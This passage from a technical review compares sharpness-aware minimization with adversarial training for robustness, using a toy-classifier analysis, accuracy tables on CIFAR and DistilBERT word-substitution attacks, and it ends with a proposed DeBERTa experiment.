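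Zhang and colleagues also prove a result for a toy classifier. One input feature equals the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$) with probability $p$, and small changes can't flip its sign. The other $n$ features are noisy, with an average of only $\eta$ in the label's direction, so an attacker can easily reverse them. Let $R$ be the weight on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the others. The three kinds of training give

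$$R_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}, \qquad R_{\text{adversarial}} = R_{\text{ordinary}}\cdot\frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}, \qquad R_{\text{SAM}} \approx R_{\text{ordinary}}\left(1+\tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2\right)$$

Both methods shift weight towards the robust feature, but SAM has a much weaker effect. With $\eta = 0.1$, adversarial training with an input budget of 0.01 raises $R$ by 11%. SAM needs $\rho \approx 0.41$ for the same increase, and a $\rho$ of 0.01 raises $R$ by less than 0.01%. Input and weight budgets are in different units, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that SAM should give some robustness, though much less than adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't carry over directly to deep networks.

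### Robustness from SAM alone

The experimental results match that prediction. Zhang and colleagues trained the small network PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested it with AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of $32/255$, a quarter of the budget in Wu and colleagues' $\ell_2$ tests. SGD and Adam are two standard ways of updating weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
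| Ordinary, Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Ordinary, SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.5$ | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The paper's main comparison is 3.4% against 25.4%, a gain of 22 points. SGD is probably the fairer baseline, and the gain over it is 14 points, which is still a real improvement. Clean accuracy also rose.

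Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when accuracy matters most, but their own results weaken the case. Adversarial training with the tiny budget of $16/255$ lost only 2.2 points of clean accuracy compared with SGD and was nearly twice as robust as the best SAM run. SAM also saves less compute than their comparison with ten-step PGD suggests, because full SAM takes two passes per batch, the same as FGSM.

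The gain from weight perturbation varies a lot with the network. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy by 11.9 points on the small ResNet, but by only 2.4 on a WideResNet and 2.9 on a vision transformer. Language models are transformers, so their gains may be closer to the smaller figures. Adding AWP to adversarial training on the small ResNet gained 0.6 points under $\ell_\infty$ training and 1.5 under $\ell_2$, where accuracy was already much higher, at 80–85%.

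An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), tested CIFAR-100 networks at four attack budgets and showed how quickly the protection disappears as the budget grows. The second column gives the length of the largest change each budget allows, which an $\ell_\infty$ attack reaches by changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by the full budget.

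| Test budget | Longest change | Ordinary | SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, 16/255 | 16/255 | 44.5% | 57.0% | 66.3% |
| $\ell_2$, 32/255 | 32/255 | 21.2% | 36.2% | 57.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | 55/255 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 52.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 111/255 | 1.7% | 6.5% | 31.4% |

At $2/255$, the network trained with SAM had lost nearly all its robustness, while even the one given the mildest adversarial training classified almost a third of the images correctly. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is four times as large. SAM makes a network somewhat harder to fool with very small changes, but these results give no reason to expect it to withstand the attacks used in the rest of the image literature.

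### SAM against word substitutions

Zhang and colleagues also ran the only attack test on text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews for three epochs. For comparison, they trained other copies, each on data that included adversarial texts from one of three word-substitution attacks. They then tested the models with two attacks, PSO and IGA, which search for combinations of replacement words.

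| Training | Clean accuracy | PSO success | IGA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 84.6% | 17.1% | 74.5% |
| With PSO texts | 83.8% | 16.9% | 86.8% |
| With IGA texts | 84.0% | 22.1% | 71.7% |
| With TextFooler texts | 83.6% | 21.1% | 72.9% |

When only reviews the model had classified correctly were attacked, SAM raised accuracy under IGA from about 13% to 22%, and under PSO from 65% to 70%. These gains are modest, but SAM did not reduce clean accuracy.

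Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurt overall robustness, because its average attack success rates were 2.9 and 2.6 points higher than SAM's. But both averages were lower than with ordinary training. SAM helped against both PSO and IGA without training on texts from either attack, which is the clearest evidence in its favor. Training on PSO texts helped against PSO but made IGA slightly more successful. Training on TextFooler texts also helped against both attacks, less than SAM did against PSO but more against IGA.

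The result needs Raina and colleagues' temperature check because SAM can change a model's confidence, which both search attacks rely on. Zhang and colleagues don't report this check, and they didn't include FGM, PGD or FreeLB on the embeddings.

### Attackers who change the weights

Weight perturbation has a more direct use when the attacker can alter the model itself. Unlearning trains a model to lose an unwanted behaviour, but a little further fine-tuning often brings the behaviour back. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) adds SAM to unlearning for models that handle both images and text, so that hallucinations stay removed after such relearning. Here the training perturbation and the attack both move the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+v$. However, relearning can move them much further than $\rho$, and training against weight attacks has not reliably protected image networks from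 those attacks.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains the same language model with FGM, PGD and AWP and then attacks each version. A useful experiment would fine-tune one model, such as DeBERTa, on the datasets Yang and colleagues used, with their budget of 60 passes per text:

| Training | Passes per batch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 60 |
| AWP on unaltered text | 2 | 30 |
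| FGM | 2 | 30 |
| FGM with AWP | 3 | 20 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 20 |
| PGD-3 | 4 | 15 |
| PGD-3 with AWP | 5 | 12 |

Comparing the second and third rows would show whether a single extra gradient helps more when used to perturb the weights or the embeddings. Comparing FGM plus AWP with PGD-2 would settle the same question for a second extra gradient, a question the image experiments left open.

Each method would need the same number of tuning runs, since the results depend heavily on the perturbation budget. The experiment would also need several random seeds, a temperature fitted before each attack, and attacks that no version trained on. Also measuring accuracy under attack on the training texts would show whether these models have a robust generalization gap that AWP could close.
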